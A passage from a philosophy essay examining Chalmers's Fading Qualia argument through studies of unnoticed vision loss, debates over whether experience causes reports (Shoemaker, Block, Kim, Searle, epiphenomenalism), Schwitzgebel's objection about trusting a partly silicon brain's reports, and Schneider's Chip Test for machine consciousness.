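### Glaucoma patients who see no black patches

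Glaucoma is a better test of Chalmers's reply because it damages the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye without affecting the patient's reasoning. The loss usually develops slowly, as Joe's does. Public information about glaucoma often shows this loss as a black tunnel or black patches covering parts of a scene.

Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, asked 50 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London whether this was what they saw. All of them had glaucoma in both eyes but could still see fine detail in the centre of their vision. They looked at six versions of the same outdoor photograph and chose the one closest to their own experience of their vision loss:

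| Version of the photograph | Patients who chose it |
|---|---|
| Blurred patches | 27 (54%) |
| Unaltered | 13 (26%) |
| Missing patches, filled in to match the surroundings | 8 (16%) |
| Tunnel with blurred edges | 2 (4%) |
| Tunnel with black edges | 0 |
| Black patches | 0 |

The 13 patients who chose the unaltered photograph said they were completely unaware of their vision loss. On average they had lost less vision than the others, but this explains only part of the result, because some patients with similar damage chose different pictures. The method has a weakness, since patients had to judge the photographs with the same damaged vision they were trying to describe.

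Larger losses can also go unnoticed. *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* (Peli, Goldstein and Jung, 2023) discusses a study of patients with macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. Most patients with a blind area common to both eyes were completely unaware of it, even when it was very large, though 44 per cent said that objects sometimes disappeared.

Peli and colleagues suggest that the visual system cuts out the part of the scene that falls in the blind area and draws the surroundings together, leaving no visible hole. They illustrated this with software that shrinks photographs by removing thin, winding lines of pixels. When they removed a small area over a man's shoulder, the shoulder looked narrower and the join was hard to see. Patients with a small blind area near the centre of their vision had similarly reported that one of a person's shoulders looked thinner than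 the other. This agreement is encouraging, but they present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs clinical tests. The brain may instead fill the gap with something like its surroundings.

Neither explanation makes the patient much like Joe. If the brain fills the gap, the patient experiences something there, and is wrong about the scene but not about the experience. If the brain closes the gap, the patient experiences nothing there, but need not believe otherwise. Most of us have no visual experience of what is behind our heads, and we don't see a black patch there either. The patient wrongly assumes that nothing is missing, whereas Joe looks straight at a red uniform, sees pale pink and judges that he sees bright red. Glaucoma is therefore evidence against the idea that people always notice when part of their experience disappears, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they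 can correctly describe the experience they have.

Glaucoma patients can also find out that they are wrong. Many of the patients Crabb and colleagues interviewed had noticed difficulties with everyday tasks such as driving or finding the cursor on a computer screen. Eye tests reveal the blind areas, and so can a screen of flickering dots. Inoue, Koike and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective perception of visual field defects using random noise-moving images*, explain that such images can make patients without symptoms aware of their defects. They tested 205 eyes with glaucoma and asked people to draw any shadows they saw among the dots. Joe would see no shadows, or at least would draw only those he would have drawn before his operation.

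### Healthy people who miss the loss of colour

Healthy people can overlook a large change in what they see. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 volunteers virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and let them look around filmed scenes such as a symphony rehearsal. Each person explored at least five scenes for 20 seconds each. The last scene began in full colour, but after seven seconds the colour started to fade outside a circle around the point where the person was looking. Five seconds later everything outside the circle was grey, and it stayed grey until the end. The circle moved with the person's gaze, so they saw colour wherever they looked.

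Afterwards the experimenters asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether anything had been different about the colours. They counted people as unaware only if they answered no every time and still said they had missed the change after being shown it. The experimenters tested four sizes of circle on 40 people each. The smallest had a radius of 10 degrees, roughly 10 centimetres at arm's length, and covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field. With that circle, 30 per cent of people failed to notice the change. The figure rose to 50 per cent with a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65 per cent with 25 degrees and 83 per cent with 32.5 degrees.

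These volunteers had no impairment that could explain their error, so Chalmers cannot answer as he does about blindness denial. He can say instead that they were not attending to the edges of the scene. Once the experimenters pointed out the grey surroundings, every volunteer could see them and was astonished to have missed them.

In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the trick watched for the loss of colour and pressed a button when they saw it. On average, they still missed it about half the time when the grey area began 37.5 degrees from the centre of their gaze. Cohen and colleagues point out that the circle still in colour then covers less than a third of the visual field. But the headset showed only about 45 degrees in each direction, so the experimenters were removing colour from a fairly narrow band, and the colour was completely absent for only a second.

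What the volunteers got wrong depends on what they were experiencing when the surroundings turned grey. Their experience may have lost its colour too, in which case they missed a large change in it. Or the edges of their experience may never have had much colour. They would then have lost little, but would have been wrong all their lives about how colourful their experience was. If instead their brains kept supplying the missing colour, they were right about their experience and wrong only about the scene.

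Cohen and colleagues do not choose between these explanations. They also consider whether people noticed the change and immediately forgot it. They think this is unlikely with such a striking change, but admit that it may be logically impossible to rule out by asking questions afterwards. Rosenholtz (2020) argues in *Demystifying visual awareness* that peripheral vision may preserve much useful information but lose what people need for particular tests, so a poor result does not show that their experience was poor.

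Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to study several scenes and later turn their heads towards part of one. Six first saw the neighbouring part of the scene, and six saw plain grey. When the new view had colour only in the middle, a third of the first group noticed, compared with nobody in the second. Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory of familiar places may support the impression of a colourful world. The result fits better with memory creating an expectation of colour than with memory filling in the missing colour, which should have made the first group less likely to notice the loss. With only six people in each group, however, the evidence is very weak.

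People can fail to notice wrong colours as well as absent ones, which brings the evidence closer to Dancing Qualia. Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* describes an experiment by Cohen and Rubenstein in which everything outside a small central patch was either grey or the wrong colour, such as blue trees or a red swimming pool. When people were looking for faces in the centre, 75 per cent missed the change, but only 40 per cent missed it when judging whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, probably because this required less attention to the centre. Chalmers's subject, by contrast, is looking straight at the apple when it turns from red to blue.

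The colour experiments come closest to Joe's case because the volunteers were healthy and rational. But the light entering their eyes changed, and so did the signals reaching their brains, so any fading of their experience came with a change in functioning. The patients' functioning had changed too, since their eyes or brains no longer responded as they had before. Joe's defenders can fairly say that lucid people overlook enormous gaps in their vision, and perhaps that most of us are wrong about how much colour we experience, but they cannot point to anyone whose experience changed while all the processing stayed the same.

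However, nobody could identify such a person even if many existed. Researchers found the people in these studies because a test, a collision with the furniture or a second look at the scene revealed what they had missed. Joe would pass every test and agree with everyone else about what was in front of him. Chalmers appeals to "every case with which we are familiar", but those cases could not include one like Joe's, so the lack of a known case is no evidence that it never happens.

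## Whether noticing requires experience to be a cause

The people in these studies could find out what they had missed because the loss changed something they could do. In the silicon brain, the loss of experience changes nothing that the brain does. This suggests an argument against the noticed version that doesn't depend on how good people are at introspection:

1. To notice that your experience has changed is to judge that it has changed, and to judge this *because* it has changed.
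2. In a brain whose chips preserve its functional organisation, the processes behind the patient's judgements run just as they would have run without the surgery.
3. So the change in experience makes no difference to what the patient judges.
4. So the patient does not judge that their experience has changed because it has changed.
5. So the patient does not notice the change.

The word "because" in the first step matters. Suppose a hypochondriac wakes up every Monday convinced that colours look paler than they used to. If one Monday they really do look paler, the hypochondriac is right but has not noticed anything, since he would have had the same thought anyway. Chalmers argued that there is no room in a functional isomorph for a new belief such as "I'm going blind". On the present objection, even if that belief did arise, it would count as noticing only if the loss of experience had caused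 it.

The steps also raise a worry about people who haven't had the surgery. The patient said "It looks red" before the operation and still says it afterwards, without any visual experience. If the patient can say this without the experience, perhaps the experience never caused the words. If that is so, the way a tomato looks to healthy people has nothing to do with their saying that it looks red, and it becomes unclear how anyone knows that they have experiences.

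### Shoemaker's case against absent qualia

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used this worry to argue that a functional isomorph without experience is impossible. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had suggested that two states might have the same causes and effects while only one of them felt like anything. In *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), Shoemaker replied that one effect of pain is the belief that one is in a state that feels a certain way. A state with all the effects of pain would produce this belief too. Someone in that state would wince, complain and sincerely believe they were in pain, and they could not discover otherwise by introspection.

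Shoemaker asked what right any of us has to be sure that we are not like this. A brain scan would not help. Suppose it showed that a man who seemed to be in pain lacked some neural state that the rest of us are in when we think we are in pain. This would be evidence that his pain was not real only if we already knew that ours was, and we have the same kinds of evidence about ourselves as he has about himself.

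Shoemaker concluded that if absent qualia were possible, nobody could know how anything felt, even to themselves. Since people do know this, he held that absent qualia are not even logically possible, a stronger conclusion than Chalmers's. He denied assuming that untestable claims are meaningless, but he did assume a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about a feature only if it makes a difference to what happens. His argument leaves room for inverted qualia, because someone who sees blue where others see red still has an experience that affects what they believe.

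### Block's substitute causes

In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepted that we know how our pains feel and did not dispute the causal theory of knowledge. He objected to an earlier step, the inference from the possibility of absent qualia to the claim that the feeling of a real pain has no effects. He used the term "ersatz pain" for a state that has the causes and effects of pain without the feeling. Ersatz pain and real pain might produce those effects in different ways, and the feeling might be crucial to how real pain produces them.

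Block compared this to a hydraulic computer, which works by moving fluid. Engineers could build an electrical device with the same functional organisation and no fluid, but nobody would infer that the fluid in the hydraulic computer does nothing. Similarly, some mousetraps work without springs, but a trap that has a spring still needs it. Block thought Shoemaker was picturing felt qualities as something like the colours of the wires in a sealed computer. Whether the wires are red or green doesn't affect how the machine works, so nobody outside could ever find out their colour.

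The same reasoning applies to a patient who looks at a tomato before the surgery and again after it:

```
Before:   neural process  →  experience of red  →  "It looks red"

After:    silicon process  →  "It looks red"
```

On this view, the experience is one of the causes of the patient's report before the surgery, and the silicon process takes its place afterwards. Both claims can be true, so the second does not show that the experience had no effect before the surgery. To show that, the surgeons would have to remove the experience, leave the neural process as it was, and find that the patient still said the same thing. Instead, they remove the experience and the neural process together and install a new cause.

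The second diagram does not show that the first is correct, however. The neural process might have produced the report directly, with the experience as a side effect:

```
neural process  →  "It looks red"
      ↓
experience of red
```

The surgery would have the same result in this case, so the silicon story by itself leaves open whether experience normally causes people's reports.

Block thought that an ambiguity made Shoemaker's argument look better than it was. The claim that the feeling makes no difference to what pain does could mean that a real pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects. The causal theory would then imply that we could not know about the feeling, but the possibility of ersatz pain does not show that real pain is like this. The claim could also mean only that some other state could have the same effects without the feeling. This does follow from the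 possibility of ersatz pain, but it gives us no reason to think that we cannot know about the feeling of a real pain. Functionalists can easily miss the difference, because on their view any state with the same causal role as pain is pain. Block pointed out that they cannot assume this when functionalism itself is in dispute.

This convincingly answers the worry about healthy people, but it doesn't extend to Searle's patient. Once the silicon process has taken over, the patient's judgements no longer depend on whether there is any experience, so the five steps still apply.

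It also leaves part of Shoemaker's challenge unanswered, which is to explain how people know their own pain is real if ersatz pain would convince them just as completely. In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, his 1981 reply to Block, Shoemaker stressed that functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind if a state without feeling can be functionally equivalent to pain.

Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, compares the challenge to the doubt about whether we might be hallucinating. One common answer to that doubt is that people can know things through their senses as long as their senses are in fact reliable. Macpherson agrees that the possibility of error does not rule out knowledge. But she finds this answer unsatisfying for our own experience, because it establishes only that we know if certain conditions hold, and she thinks she knows unconditionally that she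 has experiences. She proposes that introspecting a real experience differs in kind from what happens in a being that merely judges that it has one.

On a view like this, the patient knows before the surgery that the tomato looks red, but afterwards only seems to know it. Nothing the patient said or did would show when the knowledge was lost.

### When the chips copy every neuron

Block's own example of a system that might have ersatz pain is a body with a hollow head. Inside, a little man watches a bank of lights connected to the sense organs. He looks up each pattern of lights in an enormous table, writes a new number on a blackboard and presses the buttons the table specifies. The body behaves as yours would, but what happens in its head is nothing like what happens in yours, so it is easy to believe that the man's work has replaced something your experience does.

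The surgeons' chips copy the original much more closely than the man's blackboard does. The blackboard holds a single number, while a functional isomorph has a separate part for every neuron, and each part affects its neighbours as that neuron did. If copying the neurons' effects one by one is enough to reproduce the patient's reports, it is harder to see what experience contributed.

The signals and chemicals that reach a neuron in the patient's visual cortex, together with the neuron's own physical state, might not fully determine when it fires. Experience could then sometimes make it fire when it would otherwise have stayed silent. A chip that responded only to physical signals would miss these firings, and the patient's behaviour would change as the surgery went on. The surgeons could prevent that by making the chips imitate the influence of experience as well. Block's answer would then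 fit, because the chips would have taken over the causal role that experience had. But this requires gaps in the physical causes of what neurons do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), the central motivation for thinking that experience has no physical effects is the belief that there are no such gaps.

Now suppose that physical causes do determine when each neuron fires. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that this threatens to leave mental properties without any effects, a difficulty known as the causal exclusion problem. The physical properties of neural events, together with the connections between neurons, are enough to produce later neural events and, through them, the movements of the mouth. The patient's report could have a complete mental cause as well, but few philosophers believe that everything people do has two complete causes. Caesar's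 death may have had two, if two of his stab wounds were each enough to kill him, but the stabbings were separate events that happened to coincide.

Some philosophers answer Kim by questioning what he means by a cause. If calling something a cause only means that the effect depends on it in the right way, pain can count as a cause of "Ouch!" even though neurons physically produce the whole response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that epiphenomenalists can accept this use of "cause" and still consider their view correct, since they were denying that experience helps to produce behaviour.

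Shapiro and Sober argued in 2007 that Kim's opponents do not have to show that experience has any additional effect of its own. In their example of a proper test, a researcher cuts off the tails of parent mice without changing their genes. If the offspring still have tails of normal length, the parents' tails did not determine that length. The corresponding test on experience would require removing a felt quality while keeping the neural state that realises it, which nobody could do. Shapiro and Sober conclude that it makes no sense to complain that experience contributes nothing beyond what its neural basis contributes.

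This supports Block, because the silicon surgery is not the missing test either. It removes the neural basis along with the experience. That takes away a reason to think experience has no effects, but it doesn't show that it has any. Block's answer still holds after every neuron is copied only if experience helps to cause what its neural basis causes, and the exclusion problem is about whether it does.

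### Searle's pistons

Searle thinks it is obvious that experience has effects. In his 1997 exchange with Chalmers, he rejected the claim that you cannot say "I am in pain" because you are in pain. Searle answered that he sometimes says these words "precisely because I am in pain". He said that he experiences the pain, his report of it, and the fact that he makes the report because of the pain.

People can be wrong about causes, even the causes of their own actions. Someone who touches a hot stove may say that the pain made them pull their hand away, although the hand moves before the pain begins. Searle's patient also shows that people can report pain without feeling it, since by the last stage the voice could say "I am in pain" when no one was in pain. But by Block's reasoning, Searle can consistently say that pain explains his own complaints even though silicon explains the patient's.

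Searle answers the exclusion problem by arguing that experience is a higher-level feature of neural activity, so the two do not compete as causes. Ananth, in *The Scientific Study of Consciousness*, quotes Searle's comparison with a car engine. The behaviour of a piston's molecules fully explains why it is solid, but its solidity still has effects, which is why engineers can make pistons out of steel and not out of butter. Searle likewise expects neuroscience to explain how a conscious decision raises an arm, without showing that the decision had no effect.

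He also imagines somebody threatening to shoot him unless he releases acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, where his motor neurons meet his muscles. He would comply by trying to raise his arm, so a mental state would change his body chemistry.

Ananth thinks this example conflicts with Searle's distinction between two kinds of emergent feature. The first kind arises from the causal interactions of a system's parts. The second would also have powers that those interactions could not explain. Searle says that consciousness belongs to the first kind and that he cannot think of anything in the second. Ananth argues that if a decision can act on the body's chemistry, Searle has given it powers of the second kind. But Searle can reply that the decision is itself a pattern of neural activity, which physically leads to the release of acetylcholine. The decision needs no new power to do this, just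 as a solid piston needs none to push a rod.

The distinction is a bigger problem for the version in which the patient notices the loss. In a functional isomorph, the loss of colour would have to horrify the patient without changing how the brain's parts affect one another. This looks like the kind of power that Searle says nothing has.

The piston is also a poor model for a brain that works normally without experience. A ceramic piston that did everything a steel one does would have to be solid too. If experience is to neurons as solidity is to molecules, chips that do everything neurons do should produce it. A ceramic piston might lack the colour of steel, but the colour has no effect on how the engine runs. If experience has effects in a normal brain and is still missing from its silicon copy, it has to be more like the fluid in Block's computer, which can be replaced by something quite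 different that does the same job.

That is possible, but the fluid acts locally, by pushing on individual valves. Searle says that consciousness belongs to whole systems of neurons. He would need to explain how it helps individual neurons do what they do, so that a chip replacing a neuron could also replace consciousness's contribution. Neither he nor Block explains this.

### Knowing about experiences that cause nothing

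Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience has no physical effects. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley accepted this view and compared experience to a train's whistle, which does not help to pull the carriages. Critics say that the view undermines itself. An epiphenomenalist who says "I am in terrible pain" has to admit that the pain did not produce these words, so it seems that they would have said the same thing without any pain, and would have given the same arguments for epiphenomenalism without any experience.

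The philosopher William Robinson replies that a brain state can carry knowledge of a pain without being caused by it. The knowledge requires only that the brain state would not have occurred unless the pain had, which holds if one neural process reliably produces both. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm for the same reason. *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) describes many of Robinson's arguments as attempts to shift the burden of proof by suggesting that rival views have just as much trouble explaining how we know our own minds.

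Robinson's reply works only where the link between neural process and experience is intact. In the unnoticed version, the surgeons break that link, so the patient says "It looks red" whether or not anything looks red to them, and the report no longer indicates an experience. An epiphenomenalist and Block can therefore both say that people with ordinary brains know about their experiences and the patient does not. Neither has to accept that the possibility of a silicon brain without experience threatens that knowledge.

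Another reply uses the way we learn words to explain how reports of experience could be right without experience causing them. Children learn "red" when red things put their brains into a certain state and adults say the word. The same brain state later makes them use the word themselves and also produces the red experience, so their reports will name the right kind of experience as long as their brains are working normally. But the silicon patient learned the words in the same way, and cannot discover that conditions are no longer normal.

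Chalmers questions the assumption that we know about experience through its effects. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, he contrasts beliefs about experience with beliefs about height. If a two-metre man looks one metre tall to you, your idea of his height will match how tall he looks, not how tall he is. His height can influence your belief only through your experience or judgement of it. But on Chalmers's view, you are directly acquainted with the experience itself, which can be part of your belief about it. In *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, Bayne argues that acquaintance cannot make us as certain about our experiences as Chalmers had claimed.

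Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, applies the idea to noticing. When she notices that her leg itches, the itch is part of her noticing, so it does not have to cause the noticing. A twin without experience might scratch and say the same words but would not notice anything. The view is partly a reply to Kirk, who imagines that the brain also produces tiny electrical patterns that mirror its activity but have no effect on it. We would know nothing about these patterns, so Kirk asks why we should know anything about experiences that are equally ineffective. Yetter-Chappell answers that every experience must belong to someone, so experiences are parts of a person's mind, unlike Kirk's patterns.

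The strength of this answer depends on what we take a person to be. Kirk thinks noticing and remembering require processes that experience can affect, so he would not accept that having an experience as part of one's mind is enough for either. Yetter-Chappell replies that Kirk assumes a physicalist account of noticing, which an epiphenomenalist has no reason to accept.

If she is right, one can notice an experience without the experience causing anything, so the first step of the objection is false. But this does not help Searle's patient much. Yetter-Chappell suggests that conscious thoughts and noticings run parallel to the brain processes that generate them. In a functional isomorph, these are the processes that accompanied contented thoughts about a tomato, so none of them would run parallel to alarm. And although an itch can be part of noticing it, a colour that has vanished from the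 patient's experience can't be part of noticing that it has vanished.

### What Chalmers grants

Chalmers faces the same worry as his opponents, because he accepts that we can explain everything people do in terms of the brain, without mentioning consciousness. Searle took this to mean that you are wrong if you think you are reading a page because you consciously want to. Chalmers replied on his website that consciousness is better described as "explanatorily superfluous" than as irrelevant. He wrote that you drink because you are thirsty, but the explanation works without mentioning what the thirst feels like.

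Chalmers was neutral on whether the feeling has effects. He mentioned the possibility that physics describes matter only from the outside, by how it behaves, while consciousness is what some of it is like in itself. Experience would then cause some of the effects that physics describes. He also thought Searle should accept that experience is superfluous in explaining behaviour, because Searle agrees that the physical facts about particles and forces do not logically guarantee consciousness. Searle rejected this way of putting it, since he counts consciousness itself as a physical feature of the brain.

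In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, a later reply to critics, Chalmers ranked this possibility ahead of epiphenomenalism, and epiphenomenalism ahead of the view that a nonphysical consciousness acts on the physical world. He also agreed with Shoemaker that his original account of how we know about our experiences was one of the weaker parts of his book. He now thought he had been wrong to try to do without the idea that experiences are part of our beliefs about them. He still held that experience is irrelevant to explaining *judgements* in his functional sense.

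These concessions matter for the Fading Qualia argument. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red while he experiences a tepid pink. If beliefs contain the experiences they are about, Joe's beliefs have partly faded too, and when he thinks of his experience simply as "this", he is right about it. Chalmers can answer with another of his examples. Someone who expects to be burnt may mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. They are acquainted with the sensation but classify it wrongly, and Joe would be making the same kind of mistake about almost everything he experiences.

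Chalmers has a harder time explaining why Joe's mistake should be so implausible. If we can explain all of Joe's judgements without mentioning his experience, why expect them to match it? Chalmers could say that a law of nature ties experience to functional organisation, and so makes experience match judgement, but that would assume the law he is arguing for. He can instead point out that lucid people's judgements do seem to match their experiences, and ask his opponents to explain why. A biological naturalist can answer that this is a fact about people with neurons, and that we should not be surprised if the match fails once those neurons are replaced.

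### Whether the match would be a coincidence

In 1879, the psychologist William James raised a similar problem about pleasure and pain. Food, which we need, generally feels good, and burns, which we should avoid, feel bad. If feelings had no effects, we might have enjoyed being burnt. Natural selection could not have corrected this, because enjoying burns would not have changed how anyone behaved.

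Epiphenomenalists can reply that evolution favoured brains whose reward systems encourage useful behaviour, and that "pleasure" just means whatever feeling their activity produces. On that definition, it is unsurprising that pleasure accompanies useful behaviour. But James asked why the feeling that accompanies reward is one we like having, and the definition doesn't explain that.

Brownstein (2025) argues in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* that epiphenomenalism also makes the match between experience and report a coincidence. People write about the blueness of the sea and describe their experience as continuous. If experience has no effects, where did this information come from? Brownstein imagines an island where neither the inhabitants nor their ancestors have ever had any experience. If experience makes no difference to behaviour, the islanders should still end up describing colours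 and sensations as we do. Brownstein thinks this is extremely unlikely unless the particles started out in exactly the right arrangement, which he calls fine-tuning, and concludes that experience must influence matter.

The islanders may not need so much luck. They would have eyes and brains that distinguish wavelengths, and it would be useful to tell one another that a berry looks red or that a stick in water looks bent but is straight. Much of the vocabulary of experience could develop from such reports even if the islanders had no experiences. It is less clear why they would come to insist that seeing red involves something more than the processing, and Brownstein's question still needs an answer on that point.

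Brownstein also imagines surgeons replacing the colour region of a patient's brain with a chip that does not produce experience. The patient can still pick out a green object but no longer sees its colour, so the choice should feel like a hunch. Because people can normally tell a hunch from a choice whose reason they are aware of, Brownstein infers that the patient would behave differently. But if the chip sends the same signals as the old tissue, the patient will say that they can see which object is green. The inference works only if experience was already influencing the neurons in a way the chip does not copy.

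Brownstein suggests that experience affects the brain through quantum mechanics, by helping to select which of several possible outcomes happens. This speculative proposal would change the Born rule, a central rule of physics that gives the probabilities of those outcomes. It also creates a difficulty for Searle, who wants the patient's behaviour to stay normal while the experience disappears. If experience affects what the brain does, chips that lack it will not keep the patient talking as before unless they also imitate its effects.

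Organisational invariance would explain why reports match experience without changing physics. The organisation that leads someone to say "It looks red" would also give them the experience of red, whether in neurons or in silicon. But Chalmers thinks the law pairing that organisation with that experience could logically have been different. Yetter-Chappell, who also relies on such laws, admits it may seem bizarre that under different laws she would have believed that pain is good. Such laws can explain why our reports are reliable in the actual world, but not why the laws pair brain states with experiences that fit those reports.

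## Whether reports from a partly replaced brain can be trusted

We have only seen reports match experience in people whose brains are made of neurons. Joe, the spectator at the basketball game, has a brain that is half silicon, and Chalmers's argument depends on its being hard to believe that Joe could be badly wrong about what he sees. In two posts on his blog, The Splintered Mind, both called *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2022 and 2024), Eric Schwitzgebel replies that anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience should expect Joe to be wrong. Schwitzgebel has long held that everybody is bad at introspection, but he doesn't rely on that view in the 2024 post.

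### Who needs convincing

Chalmers wants to persuade people who are undecided about whether Robot, the fully silicon isomorph, has any experience. Schwitzgebel starts from what these people must already think:

1. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, just as the original person would.
2. Anyone who believed Robot would already accept that it is conscious and would not need an argument. So the people Chalmers is addressing do not treat Robot's reports as good evidence.
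3. The systems just before Robot in the series are almost identical to it and give the same reports, so these people should doubt those reports too.
4. Joe is further from Robot, but there is no obvious point between them at which the reports become trustworthy.
5. So these people have no good reason to be confident that Joe is right about his experience.

According to Schwitzgebel, we could start from doubt about Robot and extend it back to ordinary people, or start from trust in the original person and extend it towards Robot. He thinks the two approaches are equally reasonable, so Chalmers needs some further reason to trust Joe.

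Chalmers does see one difference between Joe and Robot: Joe is conscious. Alex Popescu used this difference to defend Chalmers in a comment on the 2022 post. If introspective judgements contain the experiences they are about, Robot does not introspect at all, because it has no experiences. Joe does have experiences, so Popescu argued that people who hold this view of introspection should accept that Joe introspects.

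This doesn't make Joe's reports trustworthy. He says he sees bright red when he is experiencing pale pink. If genuine introspection is never wrong, this report must have come from some other process, even if Joe can introspect at other times. Schwitzgebel makes the general point that a guarantee of accurate introspection doesn't help until we know that the subject is introspecting.

### The same signal with or without experience

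Schwitzgebel argues that we should not assume Joe is right, and he also explains how Joe could be wrong. Suppose the brain has an introspection module, which he places in the pineal gland, a small gland deep in the brain. The module checks whether you are experiencing red by sending a query to the occipital lobe, the visual area at the back of the brain, and forms a judgement from the signal that comes back.

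Suppose that surgeons now replace the occipital lobe with silicon but leave the module alone, and that silicon cannot produce the experience of red. The chips still send back exactly the signal that the neurons would have sent, because they copy everything the neurons did. The module is healthy living tissue and works as it always has, so it produces the judgement that you are experiencing red.

Schwitzgebel compares this with ordinary eyesight. In good light, you can reliably recognise a green tree fifty feet away. If somebody replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that turns the red light green before it reaches you, you will say the tree is green. Nobody would find this mistake absurd or conclude you had bad eyesight.

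Joe has been compared to people who are unaware of their blindness or memory loss. Their brain damage helps to explain their mistake, but nothing seemed to explain Joe's. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe is wrong because the signal that used to come with an experience now arrives without it.

Schwitzgebel admits that this is a cartoon of introspection, and also considers the possibility that you experience whatever the module represents. Replacing the occipital lobe would then make no difference, but the surgeons could replace the module itself. In the Dancing Qualia case, where a switch changes the colour you see, you might have no concept or memory that could register the change. You may similarly fail to register a slight change in a shade of maroon after a blink. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that a change from red to green is much larger, but thinks you would miss it for a similar reason.

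The example assumes that sending the signal and having the experience are different things, which some functionalists deny. But Chalmers does not hold their view himself, and he cannot rely on it to persuade people who are undecided about it. The example shows that Joe's mistake would be unsurprising if his experience faded, but not that his experience would fade.

### Whether anything is wrong with Joe

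Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, accuses Chalmers of assuming his conclusion by saying that Joe has no "functional pathology" just because Joe's functional organisation is unchanged. Chalmers could instead list conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and point out that Joe has none of them. Block replies that the list should also include a break between experience and judgement, and that leaving it out would again assume the conclusion.

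Block also thinks that everyday cases are a poor basis for such a list, and that we should study how experience produces judgements. He mentions paralysed patients who say they are moving an arm when they can see that it is still. These patients may be wrong about their current experience as well as the arm. But he admits that in the videos he has watched, nobody asks them whether they *experience* the arm as moving.

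The patients also behave irrationally, for example by trying to walk on a paralysed leg, but Block does not think Joe has to be irrational. Joe's abilities to reason, evaluate and decide could work normally while cut off from his experience.

Block tests Chalmers's reasoning on a theory that Block himself does not take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. If they are right, replacing neurons with chips should make Joe's experience fade as he loses microtubules, even though he goes on talking normally. Block argues that this consequence does not refute the theory. In every familiar case, a person's reports come from a brain with microtubules, so we cannot tell from these cases how accurate the reports would be without them.

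His other example is a text message you send yourself saying you have just run out of milk. This is normally good evidence that you used to have some. But if the world had come into existence a fraction of a second ago, complete with the message, the message and all your other evidence about the past would be misleading. We know of no case of such massive error, but this does not make it impossible.

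Nobody seriously believes that the world is a fraction of a second old, and Chalmers claims only that Joe's case is very unlikely, not impossible. Block therefore needs a reason to think that silicon would break the link between experience and judgement. His reason is that experience depends on the brain's biology, perhaps on its combination of electrical and chemical processes. If he is right, Joe's error is much more likely than the sudden creation of the world, but the familiar cases do not show whether he is.

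### Two principles that fit the same reports

Chalmers accepts that experience could fade unnoticed under different laws of nature. Whether it could do so in the actual world therefore depends on which laws we have, and we usually need evidence to find that out. Vacchablogga, a philosophy blog, considers what the evidence could be by comparing two principles:

- **The general principle:** a rational being with no functional pathology cannot be systematically out of touch with its experiences.
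- **The human-tissue principle:** such a being cannot be systematically out of touch with its experiences if it has always consisted of the sort of material that humans consist of.

Chalmers needs the general principle, because the human-tissue principle does not cover Joe. But researchers have studied introspection only in people whose brains are made of neurons. Even if these people's introspection were perfectly accurate, that would support both principles equally.

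Carrying out the operation would not help us tell which principle is true, because Joe would give the same report either way. Vacchablogga accepts that Joe's own experience might count as evidence while he is having it. But Joe could not retain this evidence, because he would end up with the same beliefs whatever he had experienced.

Even ordinary people's reports of their own experience are hard to check. We learn what other people are experiencing mainly by asking them, so we would be using their reports to check their reports. Vacchablogga mentions some weaker checks, such as whether people contradict themselves, or whether someone who denies being in pain is wincing. Joe would pass these checks as easily as he did before the operation.

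Vacchablogga points out that if the general principle's simplicity is a good enough reason to prefer it, we can also use simplicity to argue directly that functional organisation determines experience, without discussing Joe. The general principle also doesn't follow from some broader truth about rational beings. If somebody removed your brain, put it in a vat and fed it false signals, you would be wrong about your surroundings but no less rational.

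Searle proposes looking for a feature of the brain that always accompanies experience. This would not settle the matter either, because researchers would have to rely partly on reports from people with ordinary brains to identify the feature.

### The Chip Test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed using reports from partly replaced brains to test whether silicon can support consciousness. She explained her Chip Test in 2016, in a reply to Schwitzgebel published on his blog. In her example, a patient in 2045 stays awake while surgeons insert a microchip in place of a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If the patient loses part of their visual field, for example, Schneider thinks they will probably notice. A single failure might just mean that the chip was badly made, but if engineers kept failing for years, perhaps we should conclude that the chip's material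 cannot support consciousness. If the patient loses nothing, the material can support consciousness, although a particular machine made of it might still lack the right organisation.

Schneider thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that real chips would be functional isomorphs of the tissue they replace. This matters because a patient can notice a loss only if the brain's processing changes. A chip that fails to send some of the usual signals might well make the patient complain, but the complaint would not show whether the material was unsuitable or the chip had failed to do the neurons' job. If the chip did their job perfectly, the patient would not complain even if the material could not support experience, so the test cannot detect a loss of experience when only the material has changed.

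Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, make the same objection to the Chip Test that Schwitzgebel later made to Chalmers. The test is for people who worry that someone with an entirely silicon brain might mistakenly claim to be conscious. But repeated small replacements lead to the same silicon brain as one big operation, so people who distrust what the patient says at the end need a reason to trust the earlier reports. The test is unnecessary for anyone who already trusts the final report.

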